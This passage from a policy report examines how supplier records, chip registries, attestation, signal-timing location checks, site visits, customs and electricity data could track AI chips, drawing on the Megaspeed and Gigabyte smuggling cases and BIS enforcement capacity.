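Regular supplier reports would have helped investigators most at the beginning. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 but did not ask for Nvidia's records until May 2025, at least four months later. With monthly reports, it could have looked up Megaspeed's purchases on the first day, and it would also have had reports from the server makers. Investigators asked Nvidia about indirect sales, but for many of those Nvidia knows only which server maker bought the chips.

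Supplier reports might also have exposed sales that continued after Nvidia's decision. Tom's Hardware, citing The New York Times, reported that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after June 2025, either from third parties or from Nvidia. Nvidia's list was private, and Nvidia was still naming Megaspeed as a cloud partner in November 2026. A server maker that checked Speedmatrix against the government's blacklist in late 2025 would have found no match. If every supplier had reported its buyers' ultimate parents, BIS could have seen within weeks that the group was still buying.

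Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship the chips. If that is true of the Speedmatrix shipments, BIS already knew about them and would have learned less from the reports.

BIS would also have needed accurate information about which companies belonged to the group. MSFusion, a Malaysian company on the blacklist, denies any equity relationship with Megaspeed, although The Straits Times describes it as a Megaspeed subsidiary. Two other companies on the list, Megaspeed International Pte Ltd and PT Megaspeed International, have almost the same name. If a supplier had reported only "Megaspeed International", BIS would not have known which one it meant.

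Section 743.10 would not have covered these sales, because Speedmatrix is not an American company. BIS would now learn of them from licence applications.

Better records might not have led to faster action. BIS agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025, but BIS did not blacklist the company until 17 months later. Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to the Commerce Secretary that his department had delayed restrictions despite repeated national security warnings, MeriTalk reported. Cantwell is a Democrat criticising a Republican administration, but that administration's own Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also complained publicly that Megaspeed was not yet on the list. Commerce had enough information to send the agents, so missing sales data cannot explain the whole delay.

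### The server rack in Shanghai

In November 2026 the company Shanghai Shuoyao offered a server rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. The lender's filings listed the rack's serial number and its location, a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang. Bloomberg's reporters entered the number into a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack, and that the model holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Shipping those chips to China requires a US licence.

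Gigabyte at first declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack. On November 30 it said it had traced the serial number to a machine it shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte said it didn't know how the rack reached Shanghai. It had supplied the machine as a sample, with the required export permits and a signed agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

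The rack probably reached China, although nobody has publicly established who sent it. The evidence that it is in Shanghai consists of documents, and a borrower could in theory list a machine it doesn't have. But to do that, the borrower would have needed the serial number of a real Gigabyte rack of exactly that model. Gigabyte also confirmed the shipment and asked its customer to explain.

Any connection with Megaspeed is less certain. Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to the site. Gigabyte said its Malaysian customer was not one of the seven blacklisted companies, according to NewsBricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China*.

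Gigabyte's record was apparently correct when the company made it, and Gigabyte had little chance of noticing the move. It could have learned of the move afterwards if someone in Shanghai had asked for a repair. Gigabyte believes it later sent the same customer small quantities of equipment, and it could have asked to see the first rack before doing so.

If Gigabyte had reported the sale to BIS, the report would have listed a Malaysian buyer and shown no sign of trouble. It would have become useful a year later, when the serial number appeared in a loan document. BIS could then have looked up the buyer without waiting for Gigabyte to decide whether to answer. By the end of November, Gigabyte had not heard from any US officials about the rack.

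Another company at the same data centre, Shanghai Kezhan, disclosed that it had 32 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips, or 256 chips if each server held the usual eight. The model names began with Gigabyte's prefix, but Bloomberg could not trace the servers in the same way because the documents did not include serial numbers.

Customs records can also contain clues. In May 2025 Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia, which the paperwork described as "storage chassis", the housings for storage equipment. Each unit cost $264,108, far too much for a chassis but about right for a server with Nvidia's older Hopper chips, and the product code was for computing servers. The price doesn't prove what was in the boxes, but an official with both the customs record and a list of recent server deliveries to Malaysia would have had good reason to ask what they held.

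The Malaysian government doesn't have a list of Nvidia's Malaysian buyers. After Gigabyte's announcement, Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose them and share its know-your-customer records. The Rakyat Post reports that Malaysia also has no specific law against physically re-exporting chips. Sharing supplier reports with the importing country would therefore help it find the first holder, but might not give it the power to stop the chips from leaving.

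### New owners, old sales and second-hand chips

A supplier's record can become wrong even if the chips never move, because the buyer's parent company can change. Megaspeed's original parent was 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, and its parent is now Swiftdata. A supplier that recorded the parent in 2023 and never asked again would have the wrong name on file. It could have avoided this by asking at each order, but it would have no reason to ask after its last sale.

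A company's ultimate owner can be hard to identify, even for people who investigate. According to a Chinese company database, a Japanese company named NeXPower ultimately owns 83.3% of Shanghai Kezhan. Bloomberg found one company of that name in Japan's official registry and visited its registered address, but could not get anyone there to confirm that it was the right office. A Chinese business publication says Alice Huang controls the firm. A server maker's sales department is unlikely to do better than Bloomberg's reporters, so some entries for "ultimate parent" will be guesses.

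Chips can also change owners when a borrower defaults. If Shanghai Shuoyao fails to repay its loan, the bank may take the rack. Investors also finance chips for American laboratories, so a bankruptcy in the United States could transfer thousands of chips to a lender without anyone telling the server maker.

It can also be hard for outsiders to tell whether a supplier sold a chip before a rule took effect. In April 2024 Reuters found that Chinese organisations had obtained restricted Nvidia chips from local resellers after Washington tightened its controls in November 2023. The chips were in servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Supermicro, and Reuters could not establish whether the resellers had bought the servers before the rules changed. The server makers could probably have settled this from their invoices, which show when they shipped each machine.

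A new domestic reporting rule would have the same gap on a much larger scale if it covered only new sales. Every company would start with an official total of zero, even one that already had 100,000 chips. Suppliers could fill most of the gap by reporting past sales once. Designers sold about half of the world's end-of-2025 stock during that year, so invoices from 2025 alone would have covered that half, and each earlier year would have added less.

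When a company resells chips, the supplier's records become wrong for both the seller and the buyer. Suppose a company buys 6,000 H100s and later sells 3,500 of them to a start-up. The supplier's records still show 6,000 chips at the first company and none at the start-up, when the true figures are 2,500 and 3,500. With a threshold of 3,200 chips, the regulator would question the first company and miss the start-up, the only one of the two above the threshold. Unrecorded scrapping only inflates the owner's total, and the owner can easily correct it. The supplier seldom learns of either, though it may find out about a resale if the new owner asks it for spare parts or repairs.

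### How many chips went to China

In November 2025, Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found no diversion of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Thirteen months later, he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing the chips (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Nvidia's sales records alone had evidently not been enough for it to detect the smuggling.

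CNAS published the most careful public estimate of AI chip smuggling into China in June 2025. It put the 2024 total between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS started from cases reported by news organisations and used a probabilistic model to extrapolate to undetected cases. The range is wide because the result depends on how much of the trade reporters uncovered and how truthful their sources were.

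CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave figures, they claimed an average stock of about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per listing for separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. This total gives some support to the median, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and several may have been advertising the same chips.

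Elsewhere in the same paper, CNAS concludes that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips. That is a more confident claim than its model's estimate, whose range includes 10,000. In 2023 the same researchers estimated a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their central estimate rose elevenfold after reports of large cases appeared.

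At $31,000 each, 140,000 H100s would cost about $4.3 billion, roughly 3% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025, which roughly matches calendar 2024. The low end of the range would be about 0.2%, and 300,000 chips would be about 7%. These shares are rough because some of the smuggled chips were cheaper models and some of Nvidia's revenue comes from other products.

Three per cent of Nvidia's sales could be a large part of China's supply. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. If one developer had all 140,000 smuggled chips, it could carry out four training runs of 10^26 operations at once, but the marketplace listings suggest that the chips were spread among many sellers and buyers.

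Later figures are less systematic. The $2 billion allegation against Megaspeed would mean up to 65,000 H100s over more than a year. The Commerce and Justice departments said in their joint statement that 17 defendants in six investigations faced charges over allegedly smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. At $31,000 per chip, each billion would buy about 32,000 H100s. If the charges mostly concern AI chips, the bottom of the CNAS range looks too low. The "hundreds of thousands" that the industry source mentioned in 2026 are not comparable, because those chips went to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China and many of the exporters may have thought the sales were legal.

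### Evading a ban and evading a report

Nobody knows yet how many companies would evade a chip-reporting rule. The first monthly reports under section 743.10 were not due until December 1, 2026, and they cover exports. The smuggling figures are the closest evidence, but they probably overstate how many chips would go missing under a domestic rule that only requires disclosure.

American companies have less reason to evade a reporting rule than Chinese developers have to evade the export ban. Chinese developers who obey the ban have to do without the best chips. According to CNAS, only two of the 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, so developers there badly wanted foreign ones. Smuggled chips were also not much more expensive than legal ones and arrived within weeks. An American company that obeys a reporting rule still gets its chips, with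 a warranty and without legal risk, so it could gain only secrecy by hiding them.

A few companies might badly want that secrecy. One might fear that a database breach would show rivals its plans, another might be acting for a foreign company that can't buy chips openly, and a third might be training a model that it expects the government to object to. The last two are among the companies a threshold is meant to find, so the share of chips missing from the records would be a poor measure of how well the rule works. A cluster of 3,200 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in a year under favourable assumptions, but it makes up only about 0.03% of the computing power that chip designers sold in 2025. Records that were 99.9% complete for that year could still miss three such clusters.

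A company's incentive to hide chips also depends on what happens after it reports. Most companies will file if officials only ask a few questions. But if reporting leads to long inspections or a limit on training, some developers will have almost as much reason to hide as a smuggler's customers do, and evidence from the export ban becomes a better guide to how they will behave. A regulator that expects to add such restrictions later should therefore not assume that early compliance will last.

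The government could check supplier records much more easily at home than abroad. CNAS counted six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and noted that Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly keep BIS from investigating inside China. BIS needed Singapore's cooperation to inspect Megaspeed. With the right law, officials could visit a data centre in Texas, question its staff under oath and compare its equipment with the supplier's invoices. Suppliers would also have less reason to avoid learning who their customers are, because a truthful answer would not prevent the sale.

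Export bans and reporting thresholds also depend on different parts of the supplier's records. An export ban mainly restricts where chips go and who can use them, so a single rack in Shanghai matters. A threshold that counts all of a company's chips depends on the total. If the company moves a 72-chip rack from Texas to Ohio, the supplier has the wrong address but the right total. If the company sells the rack, which counts as about 246 H100s on the official scale, the change would matter only if it moved the buyer or seller across the threshold.

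Mistakes about ownership matter much more, because they can hide a group far above the threshold. Ownership can be hard to establish, as in the Megaspeed case, where the relationships among companies are still in dispute after two years of official investigation.

Most errors in a domestic record would probably be innocent. American companies merge, go bankrupt, and sell old servers when they upgrade, and they wouldn't think to tell a supplier such as Dell. A domestic regulator would probably spend more of its time following up resales and takeovers than looking for fraud.

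## How the records can be checked against the chips

Nobody can copy an AI chip, so if everyone reports honestly, the number made equals the total number in use, in stock and scrapped. Any shortfall in that total is the number of chips missing. Accountants call this comparison reconciliation. It needs no new technology, so it is a sensible first test of whether suppliers' reports are complete.

### Reconciling the reports

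Suppose a designer launches a new chip and the government collects a year of reports from every company that handles it. The figures in this table are invented.

| Who reports | Made or received | Passed on | Still held | Scrapped | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry and packager | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Designer | 100,000 | 92,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Server makers | 92,000 | 88,000 | 3,500 | 300 | 200 |
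| Buyers | 86,500 | 0 | 86,400 | 100 | 0 |

The server makers can't account for 200 of the chips they received, so either someone miscounted or the chips left a factory unrecorded. The buyers received 1,500 fewer chips than the server makers shipped, which brings the total missing to 1,700.

The missing 1,500 chips may have been in transit when the year ended. If the server makers ship 88,000 chips a year at a steady rate, about 240 leave every day, so a six-day delivery time would put nearly 1,500 in transit at any moment. An inspector can check by waiting for January's receipts. If the chips don't arrive, the inspector can compare the server makers' invoices with each buyer's report to find out whose delivery is missing. Comparing one company at a time also reveals errors that cancel out in the totals, such as when one buyer reports 500 chips too many and another hides 500.

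Reconciliation can find a chip that goes missing between two reports, but it can't detect that a chip has moved after its last reported transfer. Suppose a buyer truthfully reports receiving 2,000 chips in February, then sells 1,500 of them in June to a company that files no reports. If the buyer leaves the sale out of its year-end figures, every number in the table stays the same. The numbers also stay the same if the buyer was a front for someone else all along.

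The US government can't yet fill in the first row for most chips, because foundries may leave Nvidia and other approved designers out of their quarterly reports. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking exports by tracing a random sample of chips through the paperwork. They rate this check "low" on its own, because even a moderately resourced smuggler can forge the documents.

They also propose an online platform on which BIS would compare exporters' know-your-customer reports with shipment records. The platform would flag any customer that had crossed a threshold without a report on file. A domestic chip threshold would need almost the same software, because a supplier that wants to protect a customer can choose not to report that the customer has crossed the threshold.

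### Chip identifiers and a registry

If the server makers and the buyers both list the chips' serial numbers, an inspector can compare the lists to find which 1,500 chips are missing and which company last had each one. The inspector couldn't identify the missing chips from totals alone.

A registry that owners update at every transfer would show a company's current holdings. With monthly reports, a regulator has to calculate them by adding up years of purchases and subtracting resales, and any mistake stays in the total. A registry entry might contain the chip's unique identifier, the company that bought it and the site or country where it is installed, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*.

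If two companies claim the same chip in a registry, someone will notice. An official who finds a chip in the wrong place can look up its last recorded owner without waiting for the manufacturer to answer, whereas Bloomberg's reporters had to wait for Gigabyte. A regulator can also pick chips at random and ask their owners to prove they still have them.

IAPS compares this remote check with the registers that phone companies use. A mobile network reads each handset's unique number when it connects and can refuse one that its owner has reported stolen. The check would be less effective for AI chips, because a phone is of little use without a public network, while an AI cluster can train models for months without one. A registry also depends on owners to report their sales, so the unreported sale in June would make it wrong too.

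Serial numbers can also be faked, because anyone can print a label. Modern AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key, which is much harder to fake. In a check called attestation, an inspector's computer sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a signature that only its key could have produced, so a dummy server with a genuine label can't pass.

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might still be able to extract the key and use it elsewhere. They propose recognising chips by small differences in their hardware, and their method re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests. This is promising, but a registry would have to distinguish millions of chips, and the hardware changes as it ages.

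### Location from signal timing

A regulator can also use attestation to check roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the random number and times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most five travelling each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 km from the landmark:

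(10 ÷ 2) × 200 = 1,000 km

The chip is probably much closer, because cables seldom run straight and networking equipment adds delays. With several landmarks, the regulator can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to respond to a landmark server in Singapore. A chip across the strait in Johor could respond in a few milliseconds. The test would easily distinguish Shanghai from Johor, though it might not distinguish Johor from Singapore.

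IAPS estimates that the method is accurate to within about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the network. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of about 20 miles at best from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, estimates about 50 miles. Accuracy of 50 miles or better would be enough to identify the country, except near a border.

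*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested the timing method on a rented cloud machine, comparing its true location with 11 false ones around the world. The timings were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones. They couldn't rule out the other two, because the method excludes places and doesn't pinpoint a chip. One of the 169 measuring points gave a physically impossible result because its own registered location was wrong, and the calculation discarded that result as inconsistent with the rest.

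Researchers have demonstrated a basic version of location verification on H100s, using ordinary servers rented from Google, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nvidia had privately shown its own version by December 2025, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. GPS is more precise, but its signals may not reach chips inside a data centre, and IAPS says anyone can fake them with about $200 of equipment.

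#### How an owner could cheat

An owner can delay a reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. The owner then fails to show that the chip is where it should be, which is a reason to investigate.

Making a distant chip look close is harder. IAPS discusses dark fibre, which is private cable with no congestion and more direct routes than the public internet. If a regulator draws tight circles by assuming normal internet delays, a chip on dark fibre can appear to be inside a circle when it is outside. The regulator can avoid this by assuming the fastest speed that physics allows, but this makes the circles much larger. An attacker could also take over a landmark and falsify its measurements. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion and recording each chip's expected site in a registry.

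A simpler way to cheat is never to connect the chip. The timing method can't locate a chip in a crate, and smuggling typically happens in transit, according to Transformer. A server shipped to Malaysia and then straight on to China might never respond to a landmark from either country. The method therefore works best if a rule sets a deadline, such as requiring a chip to respond from its registered site within 90 days of delivery.

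Some silent chips will be broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre. The centre replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the Texas cloud company would replace about 18 of its 4,000 chips in a year, so breakage would not explain 500 going silent in a month.

#### Objections from suppliers

Nvidia worries that foreign customers will stop trusting its chips, and China's cybersecurity regulator has asked the company whether location features could serve as back doors. The Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, which represent technology companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a feasibility review first. Under its own terms, the bill cannot be read as requiring kill switches.

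The technical objection to signal timing is weak, because the method gives only a rough location and does not access the data on the chip. The commercial objection is stronger, because a foreign customer may not believe the check is harmless, even if engineers say it is.

Transformer reports IAPS's estimate that the system needs 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Updating the chips' software would cost under $1 million. Nvidia had reported 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, so even the highest annual server cost is less than $2 per chip.

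Timing does little to enforce a domestic reporting threshold, which depends on how many chips a company has, not where they are. Attestation is more useful because it shows that a particular chip exists and works, which prevents a company from listing chips it doesn't have and two companies from listing the same chips. Neither method identifies who is using a chip, so one that its owner has rented to an undisclosed customer would still pass both checks.

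### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The closest commercial product to such a system is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia introduced in 2025 mainly to help data centres maintain their hardware. Customers install a small program on each server. It sends data on the chips' identity, temperature, power use and faults to an online service where the customer can see its whole fleet. The program can't change anything on the server, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can check what it collects.

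The software covered more than 100,000 GPUs by November 2026, CBS News reported. That is under 2% of the 7 million Nvidia had reported a year earlier. Nvidia had already begun requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to use the software if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia has given no start date for the broader requirement for foreign cloud companies that it announced on November 30.

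Fleet Intelligence can't identify smuggled stock by itself and doesn't provide data directly to Nvidia, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily. This seems to conflict with Nvidia's description, in which the program sends data to a service that Nvidia manages, but both can be true if customers control who sees the locations. Tom's Hardware likewise reported that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. Nvidia's announcement, as quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*, describes a tool customers can use to verify their products "for BIS audits". BIS therefore sees the results only if it asks for them and the customer shows them.

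An honest operator could use the tool to account for thousands of chips much faster than an inspector could read their labels. A smuggler would probably not install it on chips bound for Shanghai, or would remove it before shipping them. The dashboard would show fewer chips than the company had bought, but an auditor would need an independent list of purchases to notice the gap. Nvidia often lacks that list because server makers sell the chips to the final buyer, so the tool would work much better alongside supplier reports.

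Attestation in Fleet Intelligence also works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which leaves out millions of older Hopper GPUs, such as the H100. The obstacle is probably Nvidia's software, since early demonstrations of location checks used H100s. American cloud companies don't have to use the tool, so for now it would do little to enforce a domestic threshold.

### Site visits

An inspector who visits a data centre can count the machines and check the serial numbers of a random sample. Suppose the Texas cloud company claims to hold 4,000 chips but has secretly sold 400, or 10%. The chance that 30 randomly chosen chips are all present is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so a sample of 30 would expose the sale about 96% of the time. If only 72 chips are missing, the inspector needs a sample of about 165 for roughly the same chance of finding out. Sampling is therefore an efficient way to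 find losses big enough to matter for a threshold, but not to find a few missing servers.

Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits "high" for effectiveness, but one of their examples shows how a visit can fail. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, the smugglers filled the inspected space with non-working replicas and put manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers on them. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

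Inspectors could defeat that trick by switching the machines on and having a sample of chips sign a random number. They should also check the credentials of the people showing them around.

A visit only works if the inspector knows which chips should be there. BIS has export filings, but these record everything shipped to a company over time, not what it has now. Its general record-keeping rules don't require data centres to keep inventory logs. However, its Validated End User programme, which lets approved data centres receive chips without individual licences, requires them to keep these logs and report twice a year. A reporting threshold could apply the same requirements to any company above it.

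Inspectors also can't find chips at an undeclared site by sampling from a company's list, however well they sample. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because it relied so heavily on inspecting facilities. It later began to draw on a much broader range of information about each country. Sales records can provide this kind of information for AI chips. If suppliers have sold a company 6,000 chips and its only declared site has room for 4,000, the inspector has reason to ask whether the rest are at another site.

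#### Cheaper substitutes for a visit

An auditor can direct a live video tour remotely, telling staff to open a certain rack or hold up a code. Unpredictable instructions make it hard to substitute a recording, but Avellar and Grunewald, who rate video checks "medium", warn that AI can now generate convincing video in real time.

The researchers prefer random return requests. BIS would choose serial numbers from a registry and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or commercial office. An owner whose chips were in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. BIS could lend a replacement while it examined each chip. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a swapped label, so the researchers suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

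This would be more elaborate than necessary for domestic data centres, because an official could visit them. A regulator could also send the random numbers over the internet to a surprise sample of chips that support attestation, which would test the same thing without unplugging any.

### Import records and Malaysia's plan

Importers have to tell customs officials what they are bringing into a country, so import records can show whether a reported shipment arrived. The records are less useful when a shipper describes servers as something else, and they don't always identify the user.

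Malaysia's government doesn't know which companies in the country import Nvidia's chips, so it has urged Nvidia to name them and asked the United States for a list. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told Parliament on December 1, 2026 that officials needed the list to monitor whether the equipment later left Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

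Malaysia's planned disclosure rules would cover GPU imports, power use, and data centres' locations and operators. Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), which cited the national news agency.

The duty will cover only GPUs under US export controls. The government expects to bring its data centre bill to Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Until now operators haven't had to disclose their customers, and most are under confidentiality agreements.

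This would be buyer reporting, and it would be most valuable if Malaysia and the United States exchanged their figures, because neither government alone could see a gap between what American suppliers send and what Malaysian operators declare. Johari has offered to confirm information when US authorities ask, but regularly exchanging lists would reveal gaps that nobody had thought to ask about. The lists would need serial numbers to show which chips were missing, and Johari didn't say whether Malaysia would collect them.

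US customs records could help with a domestic threshold too, since TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan. But they would often list the server maker as the importer, so a regulator would still need the server maker's invoice to find the data centre.

### Electricity as a clue

Electricity meters provide evidence from a company that neither bought nor sold the chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so a cluster at the 12 million TPP threshold, about 758 chips, would draw:

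758 × 700 W ≈ 530 kilowatts

Including the rest of its equipment, each eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 95 servers draw about 970 kilowatts. Cooling might bring the total to 1.2 megawatts, roughly the average use of 1,000 American homes. That would be about 1% of the load in a 100-megawatt data centre, and in a separate building it could look like the power use of a small factory. Newer chips are even harder to spot this way. Only 334 B200s reach the same threshold, and at 1,000 watts each they draw about 330 kilowatts before counting the rest of the equipment.

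A cluster of 32,500 H100s would need more than 40 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the electricity company would know about a load of that size long before it switched on the supply.

A power meter is also a poor way to count chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* says it is virtually impossible to count chips accurately from power data, because chips seldom draw exactly their rated power and sites differ in their cooling and other equipment. A site that draws 10 megawatts might have 5,200 H100s if its servers run at full power, with cooling and other losses adding 50% to what the servers use. It might have 11,900 if the servers average 60% of full power and the losses add only 10%.

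Meters are much better at revealing an empty site. If an operator says it is running 4,000 H100s but the meter shows only a few hundred kilowatts for months, most of the chips are switched off or somewhere else. The regulator should allow for delays, since a company may import chips well before it installs them.

An operator could waste electricity to make an empty site look as if it still held its chips. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, wasting 5 megawatts for a year would cost about $4.4 million. That is little compared with the $125 million price of 4,000 H100s, but CNAS found that smuggled chips sold for not much more than legal ones, so the electricity bill could take a large part of the profit. Malaysia also plans to charge data centres for power they reserve but don't use, which would make an empty site more expensive to keep.

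### BIS's staff and the cost of checking

BIS would probably carry out many of these checks, but its enforcement unit is small. The unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal 2026, including 25 officials overseas, according to testimony by the agency's head, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*. He told Congress that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials overseas. The staff numbers support his claim, though he had a reason to stress the shortage because he was asking for money.

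BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, who investigate cases. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) relayed a report in The Atlantic that three or four agents at a time had been guarding the Commerce Secretary. Former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees had left in 18 months, including experts in chips and enforcement. On November 20, 2026, the department's inspector general began reviewing BIS's oversight of advanced chips.

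BIS carried out 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Those checks covered every kind of controlled product. Visiting each of the roughly 1,800 possible holders above a 50-million-TPP threshold once a year would take about as many checks as BIS now makes in total.

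That might still be affordable. If two inspectors spent two days at each holder's site, 1,800 visits would take about 33 full-time staff. At BIS's average of $408,000 per enforcement position, they would cost around $13 million a year. At the 12 million TPP threshold, with up to 7,700 holders, the visits would take 140 staff and cost $57 million, nearly half the current enforcement budget. The true numbers of holders are lower, but many holders have several sites, and a lower threshold would still mean far more visits.

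The table compares the checks. Where no source gives a cost, the entry is a judgement.

| Check | Cost | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing reports | Low, mostly software and clerical work | Missing reports and chips lost between companies | Moves and sales after the last report |
| Chip registry | Moderate, since owners must report every transfer | Duplicate claims and the last recorded owner of a stray chip | Transfers that nobody reports |
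| Attestation and timing | Up to $12.5 million a year, plus under $1 million for software | Chips that are silent or in the wrong region | Chips in transit, the owner and the user |
| Site visits | About $13 million a year for 1,800 holders | Missing chips and, if inspectors test them, fakes | Undeclared sites |
| Random return requests | Moderate, for freight, storage and trained staff | Chips too far away to return in time | Chips that never entered the registry |
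| Import records | Low, since customs already collects them | Shipments that differ from suppliers' reports | False descriptions and domestic resales |
| Electricity data | Low, since meters already exist | Empty sites and very large clusters | Clusters near a low threshold |

BIS could save staff time by accrediting private auditors, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, though no such scheme exists yet. An auditor chosen and paid by the data centre would have a reason to be lenient, so BIS would do better to assign the auditors itself. BIS could also use the checks that don't require a visit to decide where to send inspectors. If a company's purchases, chip replies and electricity use all agree, a visit can probably wait a few years. If suppliers have sold a company 6,000 chips and only 4,000 respond, an inspector should go that month.
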